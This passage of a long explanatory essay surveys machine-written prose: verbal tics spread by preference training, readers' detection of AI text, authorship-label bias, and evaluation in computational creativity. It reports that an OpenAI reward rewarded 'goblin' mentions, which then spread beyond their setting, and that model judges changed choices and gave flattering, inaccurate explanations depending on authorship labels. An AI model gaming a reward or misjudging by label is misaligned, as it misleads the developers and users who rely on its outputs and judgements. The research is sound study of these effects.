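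Evidence from the training process is less consistent. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a version from each stage of training. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had these versions write papers in English, "rather than" was no more frequent after preference training than before. Peng and colleagues used Chinese prompts and found that the construction they studied became more frequent after instruction training in all five open model families they tested. It rose again after preference training in the two families where they could test that stage, one of which was Tülu.

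Even after those increases, ten of Peng and colleagues' twelve open models used the figure less than people did, while all five commercial models used it more. Preference training by itself is therefore not enough to produce the habit. It probably comes from something specific to the commercial developers' data or rewards, which outsiders can't inspect.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company checked for verbal tics after users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful. That personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of the word, or roughly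 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions of goblins increased in training with the Nerdy instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, so a tic rewarded in one setting can appear in the next round's examples for every setting.

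Typicality bias can't explain the goblins, since they aren't typical wording, but a direct bonus in the reward can. In the formula, a bonus of size b multiplies the odds of an answer that mentions goblins by exp(b/β). A bonus half the size of β multiplies the odds by only 1.65, but four rounds of training with that bonus, each starting from the last model, would multiply them by more than seven.

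OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality and the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees who tested it as a programming assistant readily noticed how often it mentioned goblins. The company added an instruction against mentioning them. It describes the goblins as delightful or annoying depending on whom one asks, and gives word counts but no user ratings.

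### Do all models sound the same?

If several developers train on similar text and similar preferences, their models may give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they do, and in its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They analysed the responses in several ways, including labelling what each one compared time to, and none of these analyses supported the two clusters. They also object that the original study judged similarity against responses to unrelated prompts, since two metaphors about time are bound to be more alike than a metaphor about time and a recipe for soup. Some effect remained in their analysis, but they attribute much of the measured similarity to the shared prompt and leave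 open whether the hivemind is real.

Models also differ from one another in recognisable ways. A program built by Reinhart and colleagues used only grammatical features to identify which of seven sources had written a passage. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes were mix-ups between two sizes of the same model. Shared habits can make a reader suspect a machine, even though each family of models has its own style.

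Some of the sameness depends on how people ask. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities, so that less typical answers can appear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this method works about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse.

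### Why lists of tells date quickly

The goblin habit lasted a few model generations. Wang expects any habit that becomes obvious to be similarly short-lived, because developers will train it away. His current example is Claude's frequent use of "load-bearing", which users already treat as a joke. Wang is a commentator describing his own experience, but measurements also show the habits changing.

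Zamaraeva and colleagues had several models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the 0.11 in the human-written originals. GPT-6-sol, a 2026 model, used it 1.98 times. On a subset of the papers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used it about 0.7 times. A list of tells based on GPT-4o would have missed "rather than", though it would have included "tapestry".

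A model may also cut a phrase but keep making the same kind of contrast in other words. When GPT-6-sol revised its versions of 200 papers from 2026, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. The model seldom put a new contrast where it had deleted a "rather than", so it had mostly added them elsewhere. A direct instruction can work better. Boggia told Claude, in one line, to avoid denying one claim and upgrading to a stronger one, and this pattern became 72% rarer in Italian speeches.

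If developers remove every phrase that people mock, readers may start to object to something harder to list. In the column *Climbing Out of the Uncanny Valley*, Harrison describes model prose as fluent but "oddly frictionless" and predicts, though nobody has tested this, that its excessive polish will become what unsettles readers.

People are also picking up these habits. The 2026 papers that used "rather than" so often had human authors, many of whom probably wrote with a model's help. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted much of their paper with Claude, then deleted ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

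## What readers believe about who wrote the text

As people pick up models' phrases and developers train models out of them, wording becomes a less reliable sign of who wrote a text. Readers still guess, and the guess can change how they feel. Fowler became less interested in reading on as the suspicion of a machine grew. Whether readers can tell machine-written text from human text is a separate question from whether believing that a machine wrote a text changes how it feels, whoever wrote it. A reader could be bad at identifying machine-written text and still recoil from any text attributed to a machine.

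### Guessing wrong in a consistent way

Early research found that readers are bad at guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) studied the short texts in which people introduce themselves to strangers. Participants took mentions of family and words such as "I" as signs of a human writer, but the machine-written texts contained them just as often. In three further experiments, the researchers showed that a system could exploit these rules of thumb to produce text that readers judged "more human than human". This research predates ChatGPT, but in Porter and Machery's 2024 experiment, readers also failed to tell ChatGPT 3.5's poems from those of acclaimed poets, and preferred ChatGPT's.

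But readers who fail to tell human and machine text apart may see no difference, or they may notice one and attach the wrong label. *How long before run-on sentences are preferred to em-dashes?* quotes the writer Max Read, who thinks the second happens often. He suggests that human writing can be stranger and more difficult, and that readers mistake the strangeness for a sign of the machine.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, has a measure that separates the two cases:

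d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of machine-written texts that a reader correctly calls machine-written, and F is the share of human texts that the reader wrongly calls machine-written. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A reader who can't tell the difference has a d′ of about 0. A reader who calls 40% of the machine's poems and 50% of the human poems machine-written has a d′ of −0.25, which means the reader notices a difference but interprets it backwards.

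### What regular users notice

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found some readers who could tell machine-written text from human writing. They hired nine freelancers to judge 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing, and the other four either never used them for writing or never used them at all.

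| | Don't write with models | Often write with models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 52% | 3% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The first group did barely better than chance but was almost as confident as the second. The five regular users went on to judge 240 more articles, some by other models and some that the researchers had altered to evade detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

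Familiarity could explain the difference between this result and the earlier failures. To tell two kinds of writing apart, a reader has to know both. Jakesch and colleagues' participants knew how people write but had to imagine how a machine writes, and they seem to have assumed it wouldn't mention family or use "I". Russell and colleagues' regular users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the other group suspected any "fancy" word. The regular users also noticed that human journalists use "says" repeatedly, while models tend to use "notes" or "explains".

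Nine people is a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of the five regular users because their backgrounds resembled that of someone who had done very well early on. People who edit and write copy for a living might do well because they read closely, but a larger study points to experience with models instead. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 905 adults to guess who had written short stories. Overall, the participants did no better than chance, according to the abstract of the preprint, *Bot or not*. Those who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI did better, but those who knew a lot about fiction did not. Training can also help, according to Penn Engineering's *Real or Fake Text?*, which describes research at the University of Pennsylvania.

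If the skill depends on familiarity, it should weaken when the models change, and Russell and colleagues saw this happen with individual readers. One regular user, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT often uses, caught 80% of the articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Another, who treated informality as a sign of human writing, caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, and none after the researchers had it disguise its style.

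These models are all old now. In more recent tests, the general public has done better than guessing but worse than experts. *A moral Turing test* (2026), which asked people to identify who had written justifications for various choices, reports accuracy above chance but below 75%. Lancaster University's *Text editions* describes an online test of reviews in which the average score by July 2026 was 9.71 out of 15, or 65%.

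Participants in such tests know that a machine wrote some of the texts. Outside the tests, most people don't wonder whether a personal message is machine-written, according to the University of Michigan's *Most People Do Not Realize* (2026). Much machine-written text therefore probably reaches readers who feel nothing odd about it, and a minority of regular users may account for many of the complaints. Russell and colleagues did not ask their freelancers how the articles made them feel, so people who easily recognise a model's prose may have got used to it.

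### One story under two names

To test how beliefs about authorship affect readers, researchers keep a text the same and change who they say wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) describes the published version of Sears and Weisberg's study, in which 1,682 people rated short stories for quality and for how engaging they were. People wrote three of the six stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each participant that either a person or ChatGPT had written the story, and sometimes this was false.

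Participants rated ChatGPT's stories higher than stories by people, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, according to the blog post *When AI Writes What We Want to Read*. But they also rated a story higher if they believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories got the highest ratings when they were labelled as written by a person. There were only three stories of each kind, so ChatGPT's advantage may reflect which stories the researchers chose. The effect of the label doesn't have this weakness, because the same stories carried both labels.

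Since people favour whatever they believe to be human, Read suspects that blind comparisons don't measure taste at all. Read suspects that readers guess which text is human, guess wrong, and then prefer it. That may happen in blind tests, but Sears and Weisberg told every participant who the author supposedly was, and ChatGPT's stories still came out ahead. Unless many participants disbelieved the label, wrong guesses can't fully explain the preference for ChatGPT's stories.

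Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, swapped labels on passages of deliberately odd prose. The human texts came from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's 1947 French book *Exercises in Style*, which tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, including Cockney, science fiction and a sonnet. Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in 30 of these styles. They showed pairs of passages to 556 people and 13 language models, who chose the one that better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

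| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between swapped and correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

If the labels cancel out, the average of the correct and swapped rows should show how people judged the passages themselves. For people, that average is 54.7%, almost the same as with no labels. They slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, and the labels shifted their preference by about seven points in either direction. Participants also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of about 116, so some may have used the labels as a shortcut.

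A weakness of the result for people is that some participants may have deferred to Queneau more as a published author than as a human. The labels they saw were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The bias was much the same, but they ran these repeats only on models.

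Each labelled pair also had one human label and one machine label, so the experiment can't separate a liking for human work from a dislike of machine work. Researchers disagree about which matters more. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), about persuasive writing, argues that it is the liking for human work.

The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments, run with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, in which readers enjoyed creative writing less and thought it less authentic if they believed AI was involved. Presenting the AI as more human did not reliably reduce this effect, and neither did calling the work a collaboration. In five of the experiments, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, the researchers varied the text itself, comparing first-person with third-person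 narration, poetry with prose, different emotional tones, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. None of these changes consistently reduced the effect.

This fits poorly with the mind perception account. If readers recoil because a machine seems to claim feelings, the AI label should lower ratings most for emotional first-person writing and least for a detached story about robots. A general prejudice against machine authors fits the results better. But the participants rated quality, creativity and enjoyment, and those ratings might not have captured an increase in eeriness for some of the stories.

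None of these label studies measured uncanniness. The nearest evidence comes from Stein and Ohler's experiment, where viewers found the same conversation eerier when they thought autonomous AIs were speaking. Belief may also explain why readers in Radivojevic and colleagues' study felt discomfort with posts they had attributed to bots. In Literary Hub's *On the Rise of ChatGPT and the Industrialization of the Post-Meaning World*, the writer says machine-written prose leaves an imaginary film in the mouth, like the coating from non-dairy ice cream. The writer calls the feeling uncanny and attributes it to knowing what kind of text this is.

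People don't always avoid text that they rate lower. The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025) reports an experiment in which everyone read a machine-written story, but some participants believed that a person had written it. Those who knew that a machine had written it rated it lower but were willing to spend as much time and money on it as the others. So losing interest in reading on, as Fowler did, may be less common than disliking the text.

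### Models that mark down machines

Developers often use models instead of human readers to judge text, but Haverals and Martin's results suggest that models are no less biased by who supposedly wrote it. All 13 models were more biased than the average person. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages by Queneau and by one another, and swapping the authorship labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

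In one exercise, models' choices depended heavily on how the texts were labelled. The task was to write a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's version followed the rule, but GPT-4's broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of trials when it was labelled correctly and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. Under the human label, GPT-4o mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often under the human label, 18% of the time compared with 39% under the true one. Only about 30 people judged each version, so the drop may be chance, but they clearly did not excuse the mistakes.

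The reasons the models gave for their choices changed with the labels. With correct labels, one model admired the "extensive phonetic representation" in Wright's Cockney. When the labels were reversed, another called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, each pair from one model judging the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When a model argued both times about whether a passage obeyed a rule, it used the argument to favor a different passage in 30% of cases. When it argued both times about clarity, it did so in only 9%.

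Haverals and Martin suspect that models learn this bias from human writing about AI, and that preference training strengthens it by teaching models to defer to people. They did not test either idea. Whatever the cause, a developer who asks a model to compare the tone of human and machine replies should remove any sign of who wrote them.

### Words that somebody meant

Some readers would object to a machine-written message even if its prose were perfect, because their complaint is about what the sender did. Forsyth (2026) completes the title of *If you can't be bothered writing it* with "I can't be bothered reading it". The philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of conversation helps explain what such readers feel they have lost.

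Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners understand more than a speaker's words because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. Cooperation means following a few rules, or maxims, which the course notes *Grice’s System* set out under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
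- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher writes that the student's English is excellent and attendance has been regular, and nothing else. The reader assumes that the teacher knows the student's work and is trying to be helpful, and so would mention a talent for philosophy if the student had one. The reader therefore concludes that the student has none, and that the teacher would rather not write this. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature.

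Now suppose a model drafted the reference from a two-line request and the teacher sent it unread. Nobody decided to leave philosophy out, so the omission means nothing. The reader still draws the conclusion, and a good student may lose the job.

The same reasoning applies to an unnecessary "not X but Y", such as the sentence about Lionel Messi. A cooperative speaker denies X only if somebody might believe it, so the reader tries to work out who might believe X and can't think of anyone.

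Complaints from offices also fit the maxims. Majors (2026), in *Confessions of an Unrepentant Slop Snob*, describes a company where half the staff were furious at receiving twenty padded pages in place of five bullet points, which breaches the maxim of quantity. They also complained of reviewing documents that the sender hadn't read and so had no evidence for. The other half were just as angry about documents full of basic errors that a single pass with a model would have caught. Majors had agreed with each half at different times. Both groups wanted colleagues to take responsibility for what they sent, rather than good prose as such.

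Effort, which Forsyth's title stresses, is a less reliable test. "Yes, Tuesday works" takes no effort and breaks no norm, while someone can spend an hour prompting a model for a report they don't understand. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* offers a better test, whether the text is the sender's testimony, meaning something the sender vouches for. By that argument, generated text isn't the sender's testimony even if language models turn out to have minds, so the objection doesn't depend on what machines can feel.

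But people have long used words that others wrote, such as the verse in a greeting card or the speechwriter's sentences that a minister reads out. The words count as the sender's or speaker's own because that person chose them and stands behind them. If a colleague reads a model's condolence letter, finds that it expresses what they feel, and signs it, they have arguably meant every word. On this view, the norm is broken only when nobody has checked and adopted the text, and the bereaved woman can't tell from the letter whether anyone has.

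Readers may not make that distinction. In the 16 experiments on creative writing, presenting a text as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty, although a human partner would presumably have meant at least some of it. Fiction by a stranger is a weak test because readers don't expect a short story to be sincere in the way a letter is. A better experiment would give all readers the same condolence letter but tell some that the sender wrote it, others that the sender revised a model's draft, and the rest that a model wrote it and the sender never read it. If readers care whether the sender meant the words, they should rate the unread letter much lower than the revised one.

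### When a familiar person turns polished

*The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written by AI* (Fairbanks, 2026) begins with a man who ran a stop sign in Johannesburg and crashed into Fairbanks's car. He was frantic at the scene. As the University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* retells the story, he sent a long message in polished prose only half an hour later. A reader who had not met him, as Fairbanks had, might have found nothing wrong with the message.

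Friends notice such changes too. The essay *Why Are People Using AI to Text Their Friends?* describes emails from a friend called K. They had no capital letters, as was usual for K, but they felt "too polished at points", and K seemed to put difficult emotions into words too easily. The recipient thought they sounded like ChatGPT, then wondered whether this was paranoia.

The deviation account can explain both cases if the familiar pattern is one person's way of expressing themselves. A close friend knows that pattern best and should react most strongly when it changes. But the recipient may also have felt that K hadn't meant the words. Emails rewritten by a human friend would sound just as unlike K, so if the recipient minded them less, deviation couldn't be the only cause. If the recipient learned that K had worked hard on every sentence alone, any objection to how the emails were written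 should disappear, but they would still sound unlike K.

Over time, readers may become less likely to assume that somebody meant the words. In *The Grain of Thought*, the essayist caminmccluskey reports having read more words by models than by people over the past year, and no longer presupposes "a thinking, feeling writer behind text". A reader like this will feel less cheated by an unread message, but may also miss what people mean to convey, such as the teacher's silence about philosophy, which works only if the reader assumes it was deliberate.

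### People mistaken for machines

Readers also suspect people who wrote every word themselves. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes how Jenny Campbell was accused of being a chatbot while answering a question about mental health on Reddit. In *When it comes to writing, LLMs have won*, the blogger lcamtuf reports two such accusations and argues that no single feature separates machine-written from human text.

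Such mistakes are common among readers who don't know models well. In Russell and colleagues' study, inexperienced freelancers flagged about half of the human-written articles as machine-written. How much harm this does depends on how common machine-written text is. Suppose that models wrote 20 of the 100 messages someone receives, and that the study's rates apply.

| Reader | Machine-written messages flagged | Human messages flagged | Share of accusations that are wrong |
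|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't write with models | 11 | 42 | 79% |
| Often writes with models | 19 | 3 | 13% |
| The regular user who was misled by Claude | 16 | 24 | 60% |

When the first reader says a machine wrote a text, that reader is wrong about four times in five. The third reader is one of the experts, judging text from an unfamiliar model.

Suspicion of AI use hurts a writer even if nobody voices it, because readers judge a text less favorably when they think AI wrote it. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people chose the passages from Queneau's book 52% of the time when they were labeled correctly and 39% of the time when they were labeled as GPT-4's.

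Formal writing is especially at risk of being mistaken for a machine's. The inexperienced freelancers took rare words as signs of a machine, and attributed any text in a neutral tone to AI. Jakesch and colleagues' participants took "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, and an engineer's report or a lawyer's letter may contain neither. Read observes that people on social networks now also treat em dashes with suspicion, although they are a weak clue. The University of Western Australia's article cites a writer who gave six chatbots the same prompt and found that ChatGPT used eight em dashes in 573 words, while Gemini and Meta AI used none.

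The evidence on how readers judge people writing in a second language is mostly indirect. Many of these writers learn English from textbooks and official documents, so their prose may be more neutral and formal than a native speaker's, and would then attract the same suspicion. Russell and colleagues' study can't settle this, because the human-written articles all came from large American publications and all nine readers were native speakers. The regular users among them took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a human writer, so making mistakes would protect a writer from suspicion. The inexperienced readers believed that people write more correctly than machines, so the same mistakes could make them more suspicious.

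Detection software may not be biased in these ways. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* discusses whether Pangram, a commercial detector, is biased against African authors. The journalist Vauhini Vara ran 25 earlier winning stories from the Caine Prize for African Writing through it, and it classed all of them as entirely human. The sample is small and includes only prize-winning fiction, so the result might not hold for a job application in careful second-language English.

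Fowler's colleagues who are not comfortable in English may therefore be suspected of using a model even if they learn to write smooth, formal English themselves, at least by less experienced readers. Regular users of models will probably notice if a model did the smoothing. Read expects some kinds of bad writing to become evidence of a human author. If that happens, it would be safest for these colleagues to leave their mistakes in.

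## How computational creativity research turns impressions into criteria

Passing for human is a low standard. A curt reply to a complaint that misspells the customer's name would pass easily, but no company would want to send it. Long before ChatGPT, researchers in computational creativity, who build programs that write poems and jokes, compose tunes or paint, needed a way to tell whether the next version of a program was better. Many of their early programs could not reliably produce something that readers recognised as a poem.

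### The guessing game

An obvious test is to mix a program's poems with people's poems and have judges guess which are which. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, call this a modified Turing test. In Alan Turing's original proposal, judges could question the machine however they liked. In the modified version they see only finished work, so passing shows only that the program's work looks like a person's.

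Lamb and colleagues recommend the test only for programs meant to imitate human work. They discuss Pease and Colton's 2011 objections that the test encourages pastiche, hides how and why somebody made the work, and gives builders no idea what a failing program does well.

The test may also harm the programs' reputation. In *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, Colton, Cook and colleagues argue that such comparisons have worsened people's bias against work made by software. Someone may like an anonymous poem because they feel a connection with its author, and then learn that a program wrote it. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) suggests that researchers should instead find out which of two works people would buy if they knew where both came from.

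### Two ratings for each output

In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, Ritchie (2007) proposed judging programs by their output, just as readers usually judge poets by their poems because they can't observe a poet's mind. Each output gets two ratings from 0 to 1. Typicality is how far the output is an example of its kind, and quality is how good an example it is. Judges of JAPE, a program that made up riddles, had done something similar in the 1990s by rating whether each item was a joke and how funny it was.

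An output can be new by being unusual for its genre or by differing from the "inspiring set", the examples that guided the program's design. Evaluators can work out the first from the typicality ratings and the second by comparing the output with those examples, so Ritchie did not have judges rate originality.

From these ingredients Ritchie built 18 criteria, each an average or a proportion that evaluators compare with a threshold. Criterion 7 measures how often a program succeeds when it departs from the norm:

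|{x ∈ R : val(x) ≥ γ and typ(x) ≤ β}| / |{x ∈ R : typ(x) ≤ β}|

R is the set of outputs, typ(x) and val(x) are the typicality and quality of output x, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". An output counts as atypical if its typicality is at most β, and as good if its quality is at least γ. The formula therefore gives the number of good atypical outputs divided by the number of atypical ones.

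Suppose a program writes ten birthday poems, and both thresholds are 0.5.

| Poem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Quality | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Of the four atypical poems, 7 to 10, only poem 8 is good, so the ratio is 0.25. Three of the six typical poems are good, which gives 0.5. This program does better when it keeps to the conventions, although its best poem is atypical. Criterion 6 divides the number of good atypical poems by the total number of poems, which gives 0.1.

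The ratio depends heavily on the thresholds. If evaluators lower γ to 0.3, poem 10 also counts as good and the ratio doubles to 0.5. The same thing happened with real data, when volunteers rated 168 short stanzas by WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse. With thresholds of 0.7, 36% of the typical stanzas counted as good, but only 12% of the atypical ones did. With other thresholds, the figure for atypical stanzas ranged from 0% to 45%.

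WASP's evaluator also calculated typicality from grammatical correctness and the number of lines, so a daring stanza in perfect grammar would have counted as typical. An "atypical" stanza was ungrammatical or incomplete, which helps explain why few people liked it.

Measures of quality can also mislead. Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", scored a perfect 1.0 for quality when it invented creatures. But its evaluators had defined quality as how well a creature met the goal that Divago was already searching for. A developer who measured a chatbot's tone with the reward model used to train it would make much the same mistake.

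Ritchie meant his criteria as a set to choose from, because people disagree about what counts as creative, and a program that reliably writes ordinary poems has achieved something different from one that occasionally writes a strange and excellent one. Researchers who applied the criteria tended to treat them as a checklist instead.

### A typical text that nobody likes

Suppose readers rate a model's condolence letter 0.9 for typicality and 0.2 for quality. They recognise it as a condolence letter but think it a poor one. The ratings don't show what is wrong with it. Readers may have found it bland, eerie, insincere or clumsy, and any of these would lower the quality rating.

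If they found it eerie, the high typicality rating is hard to reconcile with the deviation account. The rating may be too coarse to capture small oddities. A letter with a greeting, a kind memory and an offer of help is still a typical condolence letter, even if some of its details bother a reader. Or the readers may have judged the letter against the wrong pattern. It may be typical of condolence letters but quite unlike the colleague who signed it, just as the emails from K were too polished for K. Evaluators could check this by asking people who know the colleague to rate typicality twice, once for the genre and once for the sender.

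If the readers were only bored, the letter's typicality may itself be the fault.

Judges may also find it hard to rate typicality and quality separately. Lamb and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which the two ratings were not independent, as one would expect if people tend to like what is familiar. Strangeness is not a reliable sign of quality either. In another study they cite, people found random statements more surprising than statements by humans or a program, but the random ones did poorly on every other measure.

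### What the painter meant by the dots

Colton objected to judging programs by their output alone, and explained why with a story. At an exhibition, an art-lover sees two paintings of apparently random dots. The first artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, and that its colour shows the artist's feelings and its position shows how close they are. The second artist mixed colours at random and dabbed them on. A week later the art-lover returns to buy the first painting, can't work out which one it is, and buys neither.

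Colton thinks the art-lover is being reasonable. People value the thought, effort and skill behind a work as well as its appearance. But they also assume software can't be creative, so they rate its paintings lower, and the low ratings then seem to confirm the assumption.

Colton proposed that a program must show skill, appreciation and imagination to be called creative. A painter without skill would never produce anything, one without appreciation would never produce anything of value, and one without imagination could at best imitate other people's work. Colton would not call the painting program AARON creative, although the artist Harold Cohen had been developing it for decades, because it could not judge which of its paintings were good. Cohen looked through them each morning and chose which to keep.

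A language model with appreciation could tell its good condolence letters from its bad ones. Evaluators would have to check its choices, because a model can explain a choice confidently and still be wrong, as GPT-4o mini was when it praised the failed lipogram.

Colton's proposal is weak because someone could argue that almost any program meets it. Lamb and colleagues describe RASTER, an imaginary program that the computer scientist Dan Ventura invented to make this point. RASTER colours pixels at random and outputs the result if it finds a similar image online. Its random search could count as imagination, the comparison as appreciation, and the finished image as skill. Lamb and colleagues conclude that evaluators must define their terms before they begin. Words for tone also need to be defined in advance, or a developer could call a chatbot "caring" because it uses the customer's name.

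Colton was also interested in how programs appear to their audience, as distinct from how they work. The website for Colton's program, The Painting Fool, had videos of it adding each brushstroke "with painstaking detail". Colton had the impression, based only on anecdotes, that people valued the paintings more after watching the program work. A chatbot's typing indicator might have a similar effect, even if the answer is ready before the indicator appears.

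### Writing about a life not lived

Readers who care what lies behind a text may object to a good poem because its author has no experience of the subject. *Issues of Authenticity in Autonomously Creative Systems* (Colton, Pease and Saunders, 2018) illustrates this with a demonstration that Colton has given at more than a dozen talks. Colton shows the audience a short poem about childbirth, says that a woman called Maureen Q. Smith wrote it, and discusses with them what its joy, pain and fears might mean.

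Colton then apologises for a mistake and says the poet was a man, Maurice Q. Smith, so perhaps the pain is a father's worry. Next, Colton says that Maurice was a convicted child molester, which makes the line "Born of me, for me" disturbing. Finally, Colton says that a program generated the poem from texts about childbirth, and tries to work out what the program meant by "pain", but it meant nothing. Audiences tend to agree that they valued the poem more when they thought a person wrote it. Colton then admits to writing it for the talk.

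The words never change, so the demonstration vividly shows how much of a poem's meaning readers get from its author. But it is weak evidence of how readers in general react, because nobody rated the poem, the presenter led the discussion, and the program always came last, after the audience had reinterpreted the poem twice.

Colton and colleagues draw a useful distinction between inauthentic and non-authentic books by human authors. Their inauthentic example is James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*, which sold over five million copies as a memoir of addiction. Readers brought more than ten class action lawsuits after a website reported that many of its events had never happened. Their non-authentic example is Mark Haddon's novel in the voice of a 15-year-old mathematician with behavioural difficulties. Haddon wasn't accused of inauthenticity because he never claimed to be like the narrator.

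The two replies to the bereaved woman differ in the same way. "I've known that silence too" is inauthentic in this sense, and the sentence about other people is non-authentic.

Colton and colleagues expect the problem to grow as programs improve. They imagine people hearing a beautiful ballad about teenage love and wondering what the software that wrote it knows about the subject. They predict an "uncanny valley" in which audiences admire the work but despair at its origin. This differs from Mori's valley because the ballad need not be flawed, and better writing would not restore the audience's affinity. Interalia Magazine's *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again* warns that people may tire of the spectacle of creative software and come to see its lack of authenticity as a major drawback.

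One of their remedies is for software to write science fiction and other speculative work, where readers expect less lived experience. Another is for it to write about its own past. The Painting Fool could refer to the portraits it has painted of about 1,000 people. They expect no objection where only the result matters. If software invents a cancer drug, "no-one will care that it hasn't lost a relative to the disease".

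Later experiments at the University of Michigan count against the first remedy. Making the characters aliens or robots did not consistently reduce the penalty for AI authorship. Readers may want a story to have a human author, whatever it is about.

### Defining the quality before testing for it

By 2012, many researchers were calling their programs creative without testing the claim. When people did evaluate a program, they were usually the ones who had built it. In a survey of 75 programs, outsiders had evaluated only 25. Jordanous (2012), in *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, reports this figure and offers a remedy called SPECS, after the initials of the title. It has three steps:

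1. Define what creativity means in general, then decide which parts of it matter most in the field at hand.
2. Turn each part of the definition into a standard.
3. Test the program against each standard and report the results.

Evaluators can use any definition of creativity they can justify, but Jordanous recommends one drawn from how scholars write about it. Jordanous found 694 words that occur more often than expected in scholars' discussions of creativity and grouped them into 14 components, including originality, value, competence in the field, independence, dealing with uncertainty, and "intention and emotional involvement".

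Jordanous tried the procedure on four programs that improvise music. According to Lamb and colleagues, musicians were told how each program worked, heard examples and rated it on all 14 components. GenJam was rated the most creative. Other methods, including surveys and the criteria of Ritchie and Colton, gave fairly similar rankings, but SPECS gave the programs' designers more detail about what to improve. People also found SPECS easier than rating a program's creativity directly, because without a definition they didn't know what to judge.

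SPECS does not require an overall score, and Jordanous warns that one may mislead. Suppose one chatbot gets 5 out of 5 for clarity and 1 for warmth, while another gets 3 for both. Both average 3, although the first needs work only on warmth and the second on both qualities.

The procedure can't ensure that the definition is good. A company that defined good tone as cheerfulness could pass its own test with a chatbot that responds cheerfully to news of a death. But it would have to publish the definition, so critics could object to it. Jordanous also recommends using outside evaluators to protect against bias.

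For tone, a developer's published account of its model's character can supply much of the definition. The second step is harder because a word such as "care" has to be turned into something judges can look for. One standard might be that when a user mentions a death while asking about a mortgage, the reply briefly acknowledges the death and still answers the question.

### Experts who don't confer

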